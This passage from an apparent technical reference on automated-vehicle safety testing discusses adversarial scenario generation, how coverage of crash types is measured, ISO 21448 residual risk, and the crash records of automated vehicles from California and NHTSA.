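Passing is also not the hardest category for every driver. TD3's overall score for passing, 0.592, was its second best of the eight categories, while PPO's was its second worst. When Xu and colleagues gave PPO a bird's-eye view of the scene, its collision rate fell from 60% to 42%, but its passing score also fell, from 0.432 to 0.393.

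These drivers are small neural networks that took about a day to train on one graphics card. Xu and colleagues left tests of more complete systems, such as Baidu's Apollo, to future work. Their results cover what a few research programs did in 2022, so they can't be used to predict what a robotaxi would do now.

### Collisions that nobody could have avoided

A collision counts against a driver only if a competent driver could have prevented it. A search that rewards collisions will also find cases where another car swerves into the ego vehicle from a metre away. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial programs sometimes break traffic rules or physical laws. In some of their scenarios the crash was evidently avoidable, because one or two of the four drivers avoided it. Where all four crashed, the results don't show whether a better driver could have avoided the collision.

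One remedy is to filter out scenarios with unavoidable collisions afterwards. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) describes simulating a set of manoeuvres for the ego vehicle and discarding the scenario if they all end in a collision. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a quicker rule, which treats a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop (about 9.2 m at 10 m/s).

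That rule favors the test designer because it can count a collision as avoidable even if nobody could have stopped in time. It allows no reaction time, and the road may well be clear two seconds before a car suddenly pulls out of a hidden side street. The paper describes the resulting figure as weak evidence.

A stricter method compares the ego vehicle with a reference driver, as UN Regulation 157 does for automated lane keeping. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a generator designed to produce collisions that the reference driver would have avoided. The reference driver would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions it produced, about twice the share for the best earlier generator they tested. This means the reference driver would also have crashed in more than half of the earlier generators' collisions.

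The share of collisions that were avoidable depends on the reference driver. It was 79.7% with a Japanese model and 97.1% with a formula for safe distances, and 73.8% of the collisions were avoidable under all three reference drivers. These reference drivers mainly brake, which resolves fewer conflicts at roundabouts, and the share there fell to 57.5%.

Unavoidable cases don't always distort a result. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports on whether driving models react to objects that suddenly appear in their path. With half a second's warning, a collision was unavoidable even with hard braking in 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in another. Leaving out those samples changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points. Unavoidable cases are a bigger problem when a program searches for collisions, because the search can end up favouring them.

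### Building the escape into the scenario

Zeng and colleagues' generator pairs each attack with a way of avoiding it. They call a scenario valid only if the ego vehicle has a physically possible path that stays on the road and hits nobody. The ego vehicle can't start responding until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes noticeable, and being struck from behind doesn't count as a failure.

Their generator computes such a path from the attacker's full future movements, which a real driver can't know. They therefore also tested a response that doesn't use this information, in which the ego vehicle just brakes in its lane after the delay. In 400 attempts at cut-ins and braking lead vehicles, the generator produced 284 valid scenarios (71%), while a conventional search with hand-tuned weights produced valid scenarios in 57% of the same cases. The ego vehicle's braking prevented a collision in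 all 284 scenarios and never had to be harder than 2 m/s², which is gentle.

They then ran two learned planners on 100 valid scenarios based on recorded city traffic. These programs choose the ego vehicle's path when other vehicles' positions are known. Diffusion Planner failed in 6% of the scenarios and Flow Planner in 17%. On the original scenes without an attack, each failed in at most 2%.

The failure rate still depended on how severe an attack the researchers chose. In a harder set of 62 cut-ins, where the attacker braked to a standstill after changing lanes, Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 9% to 58% and Diffusion Planner's from 2% to 15%. All of these scenarios belong to the category "cut-in" and were avoidable, so each failure is meaningful.

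Zeng and colleagues also used generated scenarios for training. They trained Diffusion Planner further on its original data mixed with different sets of scenarios, then measured how often it failed on 616 new dangerous ones. The last column shows how far the planner drove in the same scenes without the attack, relative to the human driver in the recording.

| Scenarios added to the training data | Failures on dangerous scenarios | Change in distance covered, percentage points |
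|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | baseline |
| The original scenes, without attacks | 40.5% | +1.3 |
| Generated attacks and responses | 34.0% | −1.1 |
| The same, with a response that keeps 1.5 s behind the car ahead | 26.7% | −3.7 |
| The same, with harder braking by the car ahead | 24.2% | −4.2 |
| Hand-tuned search, aiming for the same 1.5 s | 21.7% | −4.5 |

The attacks alone helped a little. Most of the improvement came from teaching the planner to keep a longer gap, and the hand-tuned search worked best for this even though it produced fewer valid scenarios. The planner seems to have learned to drive more cautiously in general, and it made somewhat less progress as a result.

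The comparison with the first row also makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose test scenarios in which the original planner or the one in the first row had failed or come close to the attacker. All the scenarios involve motorway cut-ins or braking lead vehicles, so the result doesn't extend to left turns or red lights.

### How current models do, category by category

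Researchers now mostly use Bench2Drive to report results by category. Each of its five skill scores is the share of routes a model completes without a serious fault (*BLUE*, 2026). The table compares UniAD from 2023, SimLingo from 2025 and TFv6 from 2026. The SimLingo figures come from *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) and the others from a second paper by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (2026).

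| Skill | UniAD | SimLingo | TFv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 18% | 57% | 98% |
| Emergency braking | 22% | 88% | 92% |
| Traffic signs | 14% | 82% | 89% |
| Merging | 14% | 54% | 73% |
| Giving way | 10% | 53% | 40% |

TFv6's overtaking score corresponds to 44 of 45 routes, and 25 of those routes are on two-way roads where the ego vehicle must handle oncoming traffic. So a manoeuvre that SafeBench's stand-in driver failed at in 2022 is now among the easiest on another benchmark. The comparison is loose, because no program searched for the worst version of each Bench2Drive route. But it shows that passing was the hardest category only for particular drivers and tests.

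The score for giving way is based on only ten routes. *DriveMind* (2026) reports that it rose from 30% to 70% after the model began to track what other road users might intend, which means success on four more routes. This gain is promising but could partly be luck.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) breaks results down further, by scenario. It covers five planners that receive the true positions of everything in the scene. The driving scores below, for three of these planners, are out of 100 and averaged over five routes.

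| Scenario | PLUTO | Diffusion Planner | InstructDriver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in on a motorway | 100 | 74 | 93 |
| Several lane changes in a row | 84 | 89 | 100 |
| Passing a parked car on a two-way road | 76 | 47 | 57 |
| Passing roadworks on a two-way road | 23 | 72 | 28 |
| Another car runs a red light | 55 | 50 | 34 |
| Left turn at a junction without signals | 31 | 18 | 39 |
| Loss of control | 100 | 88 | 100 |

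The two passing scenarios require nearly the same manoeuvre, but PLUTO does far better with the parked car and Diffusion Planner does far better with the roadworks. A single score for "passing" would not show this difference. Loss of control is nearly the easiest scenario here, although it was the crash type that caused the most lost years of life and health in 2004. The simulated skid is probably milder than those recorded in police reports.

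The driving score also needs careful interpretation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes it as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A score of 60 could mean that the car hit another vehicle once on every route and still finished. In one scenario where something crosses the road unexpectedly, PLUTO, Diffusion Planner and a third planner all scored exactly 50, which is what they would get for hitting one pedestrian on each route and still finishing.

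High scores may also reflect familiarity with the test. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, point out that developers usually train models on the same scenarios the benchmark contains. They built 100 pairs of routes with the same location and traffic, where one route in each pair had something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Success rates for seven models fell by an average of 22.8%, with SimLingo's falling from 79% to 55%.

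A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them were solvable. The four strongest models still scored zero when a wall blocked the road. Most of these walls had a picture of a road on them. One of the models had a laser scanner, which should have detected the wall regardless of the picture.

### Tests for finding faults

Defenders of such tests can reply that the rates were never meant to estimate risk. Xu and colleagues present SafeBench as a way to find weaknesses, and they want track tests before any system goes on the road. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider simulated stress tests necessary because staging the same events with real cars is often too dangerous or expensive, but they don't argue that their results carry over directly to real driving.

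One avoidable crash is enough to show a developer that a model has a fault, and an unusual scenario can reveal a fault that could also cause crashes in more common situations. Few cars will encounter a wall with a road painted on it, but a model that drives into one may also hit an overturned lorry.

The collision rate itself contributes little to that purpose. SafeBench's stand-in crashed in 356 of 390 passing scenarios. If it crashed each time because it couldn't judge oncoming traffic, all 356 crashes revealed the same fault. A developer would learn more from a list of distinct causes, each with an example of an avoidable crash, than from a collision rate of 91%.

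The reply also doesn't cover researchers' use of the numbers to rank scenarios and models. Xu and colleagues call passing the most difficult scenario and PPO the best of their algorithms, and papers on Bench2Drive rank models by differences of a few points. A ranking is fair only if the tests don't favour any of the algorithms being compared, but SafeBench chose its tests based on how four of the algorithms it compares had performed.

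Developers also have to decide which faults to fix first and how much performance to give up for each fix. Diffusion Planner failed less often after training on longer gaps, but it covered about 4 percentage points less distance in scenes without an attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often cars cut in and brake like that in real traffic.

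## What coverage means and how it is measured

Before releasing a system, a developer has to decide whether its tests include enough situations. Engineers discuss this in terms of coverage, the share of some total that a set of categories or tests includes. They don't always specify the total, and the same tests can have very different coverage depending on which total is used. Four measures are common.

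| Measure | Question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Share of types | How many of the listed types have a test? | An agreed list |
| Share of crashes or harm | How much of the damage on real roads belongs to the tested types? | Crash records |
| Share of the parameter range | Within one type, how many of the possible speeds, gaps and other values do the tests try? | Limits for every parameter |
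| Probability of a missing type | How likely is the next situation to be of a type that nobody has listed? | A random sample of real driving |

*Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, BSI's edition of the 2025 standard ISO 34505, adds coverage of a system's functional and technical requirements.

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, repeat earlier advice that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven fails this test because it has no upper limit. The number of faults found fails too, because nobody knows how many faults there are.

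### The share of types

SafeBench's eight categories correspond to 11 of the 37 types in the 2007 crash typology, or 30%. The same tests include at least one in five of the nine broad groups in the typology's 2019 revision, or 56%.

Counting types also gives a rare type as much weight as a common one. In 2004, the 11 most common of the 37 types accounted for 72% of crashes and the 11 rarest for less than 5%, so a list of 11 types could cover almost any share of crashes between those figures.

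Broad categories can raise coverage to 100% without adding any information. De Gelder and colleagues demonstrated this with drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle and measured how much of the time at least one of ten categories applied. The categories, which included following a car at a steady speed, a cut-in and being overtaken, together covered about 75% of the time.

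For the other 25%, nobody near the ego vehicle was doing anything on the list, or nobody was near it. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would have raised coverage to 100%. Replacing all ten categories with two, driving on a motorway and driving anywhere else, would also have done so, but a tester would learn almost nothing from them.

The researchers also checked whether each nearby vehicle ever had a main role in a scenario, a criterion that was harder to satisfy. Vehicles two lanes away never had a main role, and only one category involved a vehicle that could stay behind the ego vehicle throughout. The time-based figure doesn't show this gap, which matters for designing lane-change tests.

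### The share of crashes and harm

Researchers can use crash records to weight each crash type by the harm it causes. Najm and colleagues assigned every crash to exactly one type, so their 2004 shares can be added together. The measure of harm is again functional years lost.

Xu and colleagues did not publish a mapping from SafeBench's categories to these types, so the mapping below is this reference's own. It assigns each category only the types closest to its definition.

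| SafeBench category | Types counted | Share of crashes | Share of functional years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Left-turn | LTAP/OD, with and without signals | 6.90% | 8.45% |
| Red-light Running | Running red light | 4.27% | 4.87% |
| Lane Changing | Changing lanes, same direction | 5.69% | 2.57% |
| Vehicle Passing | Making a manoeuvre, opposite direction | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| **These four** | | **17.12%** | **17.03%** |
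| Straight Obstacle | Pedestrian or cyclist, no prior manoeuvre | 1.07% | 6.63% |
| Turning Obstacle | Pedestrian or cyclist, with prior manoeuvre | 0.60% | 1.27% |
| Right-turn | Turning right at a signalised junction | 0.59% | 0.15% |
| Crossing Negotiation | Straight crossing paths, non-signalised | 4.44% | 6.29% |
| **All eight** | | **23.82%** | **31.37%** |

The four best-known categories cover about 17% of crashes and 17% of the harm, measured in years lost. All eight cover about 24% of crashes and 31% of the harm. The share of harm is higher mainly because the two categories with pedestrians and cyclists add less than 2% of crashes but almost 8% of the harm.

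Most of the rest belongs to a few large groups:

- The five rear-end types account for 28.9% of crashes and 15.9% of the years lost.
- Control loss accounts for 10.6% of crashes and 19.0% of the years lost.
- Leaving the road accounts for 7.9% of crashes and 11.2% of the years lost.
- Conflicts with oncoming traffic in which nobody was making a manoeuvre, typically because a car drifted over the centre line, account for 2.1% of crashes and 7.4% of the years lost.

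These groups add up to about half of the crashes and 54% of the harm.

The shares are more than twenty years old. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, has since become standard on new cars, so control loss probably makes up a smaller share today. The totals above are good enough to judge roughly how much a list covers, but not to distinguish 24% from 27%.

### Choices that change the total

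The share of crashes covered depends most on how one reads the "Right-turn" category. SafeBench's definition doesn't mention a traffic light, so the category could also include the crash type "turning at a non-signalised junction". But that type includes left turns, and the published totals don't separate them. The share of harm covered depends most on whether "Vehicle Passing" includes cars that drift into oncoming traffic. The table shows the effect of these and other choices.

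| Change to the narrow mapping | Share of crashes | Share of functional years lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 31.4% |
| Count all turns at non-signalised junctions under "Right-turn" | 31.1% | 36.4% |
| Count running a stop sign under "Crossing Negotiation" | 24.6% | 32.4% |
| Count cars that drift into oncoming traffic under "Vehicle Passing" | 25.9% | 38.8% |
| Make all three additions | 34.0% | 44.8% |
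| Count only lane changes made to pass another vehicle | 19.0% | 28.8% to 31.4% |

Even the most generous version leaves out about two thirds of the crashes and more than half of the harm.

Coverage also depends on which crash types the total includes. A test designer could argue for excluding skidding and leaving the road, on the grounds that the ego vehicle does these itself and a test can't stage them. If the total includes only types that involve another road user, SafeBench covers about 33% of crashes and 49% of the harm on the narrow mapping.

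Coverage is lower when measured by vehicles instead of crashes, because most SafeBench categories put the ego vehicle in only one of the two roles in a crash. The 2004 crashes involved about 10.7 million vehicles. If one vehicle per crash was in the role SafeBench tests, or two where both were driving straight across a junction, the categories cover about 1.7 million vehicles, or 16%.

The total should also depend on where the vehicle will drive. Yanagisawa and colleagues counted only the crashes within each automated function's limits. They mention a survey that attributed 93% of crashes to human error. Many articles treated that figure as the share automated vehicles could address, regardless of what the vehicles were able to do. One of the paper's examples is a city shuttle with a top speed of about 25 mph. Only about 15% of the 2004 crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or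 less. If the shuttle kept to those roads, a list that omits passing on country roads might be adequate for it.

### SafeBench's claim of comprehensive coverage

SafeBench's eight categories omit both the most common crash type of 2004 and the one that did the most harm, though both were well known when SafeBench appeared. The crash records therefore don't support the claim by Xu and colleagues that its 2,352 tests provide "comprehensive coverage of known safety-critical scenarios in the real world".

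The number of tests doesn't support the claim, since all 2,352 belong to the same eight categories. Another thousand lane-change tests still wouldn't include a car braking in front of the ego vehicle.

The claim would have been accurate if it had said only that SafeBench was broader than earlier simulation platforms. Xu and colleagues found that very few of those platforms included safety-critical scenarios, and they designed SafeBench so that users could add more scenarios.

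### How many types a scenario generator can reach

Listing a type is easier than producing a usable test for it. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported how many of the 37 types their scenario generator could produce. The generator edits existing traffic scenes, and only avoidable conflicts count as valid. The last column of the table adds the harm, calculated from the 2004 figures.

| Stage | Types | Share of crashes | Share of functional years lost |
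|---|---|---|---|
| The whole typology | 37 | 100% | 100% |
| Another road user is involved | 23 | 71.3% | 64.5% |
| Public traffic data can express the type | 16 | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| At least one valid scenario | 11 | 46.9% | 36.0% |

The first 14 types to be excluded involve a single vehicle, an object, an animal or an evasive manoeuvre. Seven more are excluded because the recorded scenes lack something they need. Two need information about signals, and running a red light is evidently one of them. The other five need manoeuvres such as reversing or pulling out of a parking space.

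A type counts as reached after one valid attempt, which is a lenient standard. Zeng and colleagues made 16 or 24 attempts per type, and 38 of the 304 attempts (12.5%) were valid. Four of the eleven types reached had only one valid attempt. Without those four, the share of crashes covered falls from 46.9% to about 35%.

Among the four best-known categories, lane changes succeeded in 9 of 16 attempts and manoeuvres into oncoming traffic in 4 of 24. Left turns across oncoming traffic succeeded in 2 of 16 attempts at junctions without signals and in none of 16 at junctions with signals. Red-light running could not be tried.

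In the left-turn scenarios, the other car turns across the ego vehicle's path. The public data contained no usable starting scene for the opposite case, in which the ego vehicle turns across the path of an oncoming car. A generator can therefore count as covering the crash type "left turn across path" without producing any test of the ego vehicle's own left turn.

A type with a zero in these results may still be possible to generate. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write the formal description of each scenario. For straight crossing paths, its drafts confined the crossing car to the ego vehicle's own road, so a better draft might succeed with the same data.

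The same generator's coverage also depends on the list used to measure it. It covered four of the seven car-to-car scenarios (57%) in Euro NCAP's 2023 emergency braking tests, compared with 30% of the types in the US typology.

### The range of values inside a type

Two developers can both have a cut-in test even if one tries a single gap at a single speed and the other tries thousands of combinations. In *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hungar derives all relevant concrete tests from a finite number of logical scenarios by filling in their parameters. Even if the number of logical scenarios is manageable, their parameters have too many possible values to test them all, so engineers need a way to tell how well a sample of tests represents those values.

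One simple check uses tags. De Gelder and colleagues combined their ten categories with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle at left side", which gives 180 pairs. If a pair has N recorded scenarios and the developer wants at least n, it contributes the smaller of N and n:

coverage = (sum of min(n, N) over all pairs) / (n × number of pairs)

With n = 10, the motorway recordings scored 100%. The scores calculated from the published counts are 99.4% for n = 20 and 96.6% for n = 100. A few pairs are rare in the recordings but have little effect on the average. For instance, only 12 recordings show the ego vehicle changing lanes ahead of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moves to the right. A tester would want more examples than that of two drivers changing lanes close together.

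Combinatorial testing requires certain combinations of values to occur. Wotawa, of Graz University of Technology, looks for critical scenarios by pairing it with ontologies, which are structured descriptions of everything a traffic scene can contain.

The braking-car example near the beginning of this reference had four parameters with 8, 15, 10 and 10 values, which makes 12,000 combinations, including some physically impossible ones. Suppose a tester requires only that every pair of values from different parameters occur in at least one test. There are 680 such pairs, and 150 well-chosen tests can include them all. Pairwise coverage is then 100%, although the tester has run about 1% of the combinations.

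However, a crash may happen only when three values occur together, such as a high speed, a short gap and an icy road. There are 4,700 such triples. Each test includes four of them, so 150 tests include at most 600, or 13%.

If a tester draws 300 tests at random from the whole range and the vehicle passes them all, the tester can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the range causes failures, regardless of the number of parameters. To show that less than 0.1% causes failures, the tester needs about 3,000 tests. SafeBench's search programs find faults faster, but because they look for values that cause collisions, their results don't show how much of the range is safe.

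Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, measure safety by the size of the dangerous part of the range of situations. Their "volume-based" method doesn't require knowing how often each situation occurs on real roads, which is necessary for estimating a crash rate. The recordings needed to find this out are expensive and often incomplete.

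The cut-in formula from the section on lane changes shows how the method works. Suppose the gap can be anything from 0 to 50 m and the closing speed anything from 0 to 20 m/s. A vehicle that reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can't avoid a collision by braking in 37% of these combinations. One that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can't in 25% of them. Extending the range of gaps to 100 m halves both figures. The second vehicle still does better, but neither percentage means much by itself because both depend on the limits chosen for the ranges.

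Zhou and colleagues argue that this method ranks vehicles that are already very safe in roughly the same order as crash rates would. There can be exceptions. Suppose system A fails in 0.01% of the range, where 0.2% of real cut-ins fall, and system B fails in 0.05% of the range, where 0.001% of real cut-ins fall. A looks five times as safe by volume, but it would fail 200 times as often on the road.

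Zhou and colleagues keep the number of parameters down by reducing all traffic to three lanes and the six nearest road users. A crossing pedestrian becomes a road user who changes lanes with no forward speed, and a red light becomes an imaginary vehicle in the lane. The method can therefore compare how vehicles keep their distance, but it can't show whether a vehicle misreads traffic lights.

### How likely the next situation is to be new

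Crash shares and parameter ranges describe types already on the list. To estimate what the list is missing, statisticians look at how often new types turn up as a sample grows.

The simplest model is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who try to complete a set of coupons from random packets. Suppose there are 37 equally likely crash types. The first crash always shows a new type. When only one type is missing, each further crash has a 1 in 37 chance of showing it, so the wait is 37 crashes on average. Adding up the waits for all the types gives:

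37 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/37) ≈ 155 crashes

The first 30 types take about 60 crashes and the last seven take about 96.

Real crash types are far from equally likely. The rarest in the 2004 data, an evasive action with a prior manoeuvre, makes up 0.22% of crashes. A researcher would need to sample about 455 crashes on average to see it once, and about 1,360 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Collecting all 37 types at their 2004 shares takes roughly 900 crashes on average.

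Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use this model in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* to decide when to stop testing. They accept that someone can always find another scenario type. As *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) explains, they add an imaginary type with a chosen probability and calculate how many recorded scenarios they would need to be reasonably certain of having seen every type, including the imaginary one.

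If a scenario type makes up 0.1% of all scenarios, a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including it. A developer who has recorded that many can argue that any particular missing type is probably rarer than 0.1%. But a hundred missing types that each make up 0.05% would together account for 5% of all scenarios.

Good–Turing estimation deals with that problem by estimating the combined probability of all types not yet seen. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If many types have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet.

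The crash typology can be used to check how well this works. Najm and colleagues sorted 236 police reports by hand. Based on each type's share of national crashes in 2004, a random national sample of that size would contain about 32 of the 37 types on average, and the missing types would account for about 2.6% of crashes. A researcher who didn't know the national shares would typically find about six types with a single crash each, and would therefore estimate the missing share as 6 / 236, or 2.5%.

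The full method also adjusts the counts of types that did appear. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, a paper on language processing, gives the formula

r* = (r + 1) × N(r + 1) / N(r)

where N(r) is the number of types seen exactly r times, and r* replaces the count r. It also points out two limits. To work out the probability of any one unseen type, the researcher has to know how many unseen types there are, and the method then treats them all alike. In the crash example, it can't distinguish a missing type that dents bumpers from one that kills people.

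Seeing a crash type once is also rarely enough to test or train a system on it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to situations that appear fewer than a chosen number of times. Types that never appear in the sample of 236 crashes make up about 2.6% of the national total, while types that appear fewer than five times make up about 18%.

### ISO 21448 and unknown hazards

A vehicle can cause a crash even when every part works as designed, for example because its cameras can't make out a pedestrian against low sun. The international standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It groups scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the goal is to shrink the group of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous.

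The developer first has to discover an unknown hazardous scenario, which makes it a known hazard. The developer can then improve the system or restrict its operational design domain so that the scenario is no longer dangerous. Testing on a fixed list of scenarios helps only with this second step. The standard's suggested methods for discovery include varying scenario parameters systematically or at random.

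Some unknown hazards will always remain, so the developer must set a limit for the remaining risk in advance. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes the standard's requirement to show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios stays within that limit. The standard gives no numbers for this requirement. It lists 16 methods for evaluating the risk and leaves the choice to the developer. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that monitoring must continue after release, partly to check whether the developer's estimate was accurate.

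Besides a list of scenarios and their frequencies, the calculation needs to include how often each scenario coincides with other conditions, because a scenario may be dangerous only under some of them. Suppose low sun affects 5% of driving and left turns across traffic take up 1%. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.05% of the time. If drivers make these turns at twice their average rate when the sun is low, as they might on the way home from work, the figure is 0.1%, and a developer who assumed independence would be wrong by a factor of two.

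*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the remaining hazards may cost more than any developer can afford if those hazards are very numerous and each is very rare.

Two hypothetical systems each encounter a dangerous situation once per 100,000 miles. The first has ten hazards, and each occurs once per million miles. After 10 million miles, its developer has almost certainly seen all ten and can fix them. The second has 10,000 hazards, and each occurs once per billion miles. After the same distance, its developer has seen about 100 of them, and fixing those removes only 1% of the risk.

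Good–Turing estimation can tell these cases apart. The first developer has seen each hazard about ten times and almost none just once, so the estimated share of unseen hazards is close to zero. The second has seen nearly every hazard just once, so the estimate is close to 100%. The second developer learns from this that fixing hazards one at a time won't work, although the estimate doesn't make the system safer.

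### What no estimate can see

All of these estimates depend on a classification scheme and miss any difference the scheme doesn't record. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories* makes this objection to methods that use tags, because experts choose the tags in advance. The problem remains when recordings are grouped automatically. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, found that the coverage of such methods depends on whether the numerical features chosen to describe each scenario are complete.

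If a scheme records only positions, speeds and vehicle sizes, it can't distinguish a stopped school bus with its stop arm out from any other stopped bus. A fleet could pass thousands of these school buses without raising the Good–Turing estimate, because each one would count as another example of a familiar type. Someone has to notice that the stop arm matters before any statistic can include it.

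The estimate also depends on how finely the types are defined. With only two types, motorway and other roads, a developer would soon have seen both many times, and the estimated chance of meeting a new type would be zero. If every difference in speed or distance defined a new type, no type would occur twice, and the estimate would be 100%. Because the same recordings can support almost any figure, an estimate of missing types is meaningful only alongside the list of types it uses.

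The estimates also assume that future driving will resemble the sample. The 236 police reports represented the whole country poorly because they came from Massachusetts and covered a snowy winter. A developer who moves a fleet from Arizona to a city with snow has to collect a new sample. De Gelder and colleagues similarly distinguish the conditions a system was designed for from those it meets after release. A database that covers all the design conditions can still omit some that the system meets after release, and the researchers leave how to measure that gap to future work.

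## Which collisions and failures automated vehicles actually have

The coverage figures in the last section come from human drivers' crashes. Automated vehicles have now had enough collisions for researchers to sort them into the same types, and the mix is quite different. These vehicles are often rear-ended by other drivers and seldom crash while turning left.

### The 322 California crashes

Companies that test automated vehicles on California's roads have to report crashes to the state, however small the damage. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 615 of these reports, covering April 2018 to January 2024. They kept the 322 two-party crashes in which the automated vehicle was driving itself, sorted them by the 2019 revision of the US typology, and found 24 types.

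The table compares some of these types with the 2004 shares for human drivers. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the typology differ and the two-party filter may have removed crashes in which a single vehicle skidded or left the road.

| Pre-crash type | Crashes of automated vehicles | Share | Share for human drivers, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, lead vehicle stopped | 105 | 32.6% | 16.4% |
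| Rear-end, following vehicle making a manoeuvre | 38 | 11.8% | 1.4% |
| Rear-end, lead vehicle decelerating | 35 | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| Other rear-end types | 13 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 21 | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| Changing lanes, same direction | 7 | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| LTAP/OD | 2 | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| Control loss | 0 | 0% | 10.6% |

The five rear-end types account for 191 crashes, or 59%, about twice the share for human drivers. In most of them, the other driver seems to have hit the automated vehicle, since its rear bumper and the areas around it were damaged more often than any other part.

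Classifying a crash as rear-end doesn't show what the automated vehicle was doing when it was hit. Li and colleagues looked for conditions that often occurred together, and their figures imply at least four crashes in which an automated vehicle was hit from behind while waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, twice the number of LTAP/OD crashes. In about 13 others, the vehicle was giving way before a right turn. A test of unprotected left turns with one oncoming car and nobody behind would miss the risk of a rear-end crash.

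Only 17 of the 322 crashes were between vehicles on crossing or turning paths at a junction, but about 40% of them left the automated vehicle with moderate or severe damage, compared with 17% of all crashes. Li and colleagues studied the human driver's part in 15 of these 17 crashes. Four of those drivers had run a red light and five a stop sign. Ten of the crashes happened at night, and in about half, parked cars had blocked the driver's view.

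The four red-light crashes are missing from the table of types because the 2019 revision has no heading for them. There were also seven lane-change crashes and two left-turn (LTAP/OD) crashes, but none while a vehicle was passing in the oncoming lane. These four best-known categories therefore account for at most 13 crashes, or 4% of the total, compared with 17% for human drivers in 2004.

Three quarters of the 322 crashes caused only slight damage, so these shares mostly describe minor collisions. The period also ended before driverless fleets drove most of their miles.

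### NHTSA's reporting order

Most newer studies start from the crash reports that companies have filed since 2021 under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, companies had to report any physical contact. An amendment in June 2025 raised the threshold closer to the level at which human drivers have to call the police.

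The reports need a lot of cleaning. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. These described only 977 separate incidents, partly because General Motors and Cruise both filed reports on the same crashes. About a quarter of the incidents happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, as when the arm of a parking gate touched a vehicle. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

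Raw crash counts are misleading. Li and colleagues repeat a 2017 figure of one crash per 42,017 miles for automated vehicles, compared with one per 500,000 miles for conventional ones. But automated vehicle companies had to report every scrape, while human drivers in the United States report only around half of their crashes. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph.

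The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but most operators publish little or nothing, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

The operators also write the descriptions of the crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify which vehicle had hit the other based on these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Jang concludes that the model's answers reflected the operators' framing. The descriptions also left out the airbag in at least 20 of 112 crashes in which one went off.

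Some of the coded fields can also mislead. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "None" will find almost only Waymo's crashes. Operators tow any vehicle that can't go on driving itself, so a tow doesn't necessarily mean serious damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

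### Fewer left-turn crashes and fewer rear-end strikes

Jang compared the mix of crash types in the reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers from 2021 to 2024. This comparison doesn't require mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share, depending on which reports Jang counted as serious enough to compare. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.56.

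In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

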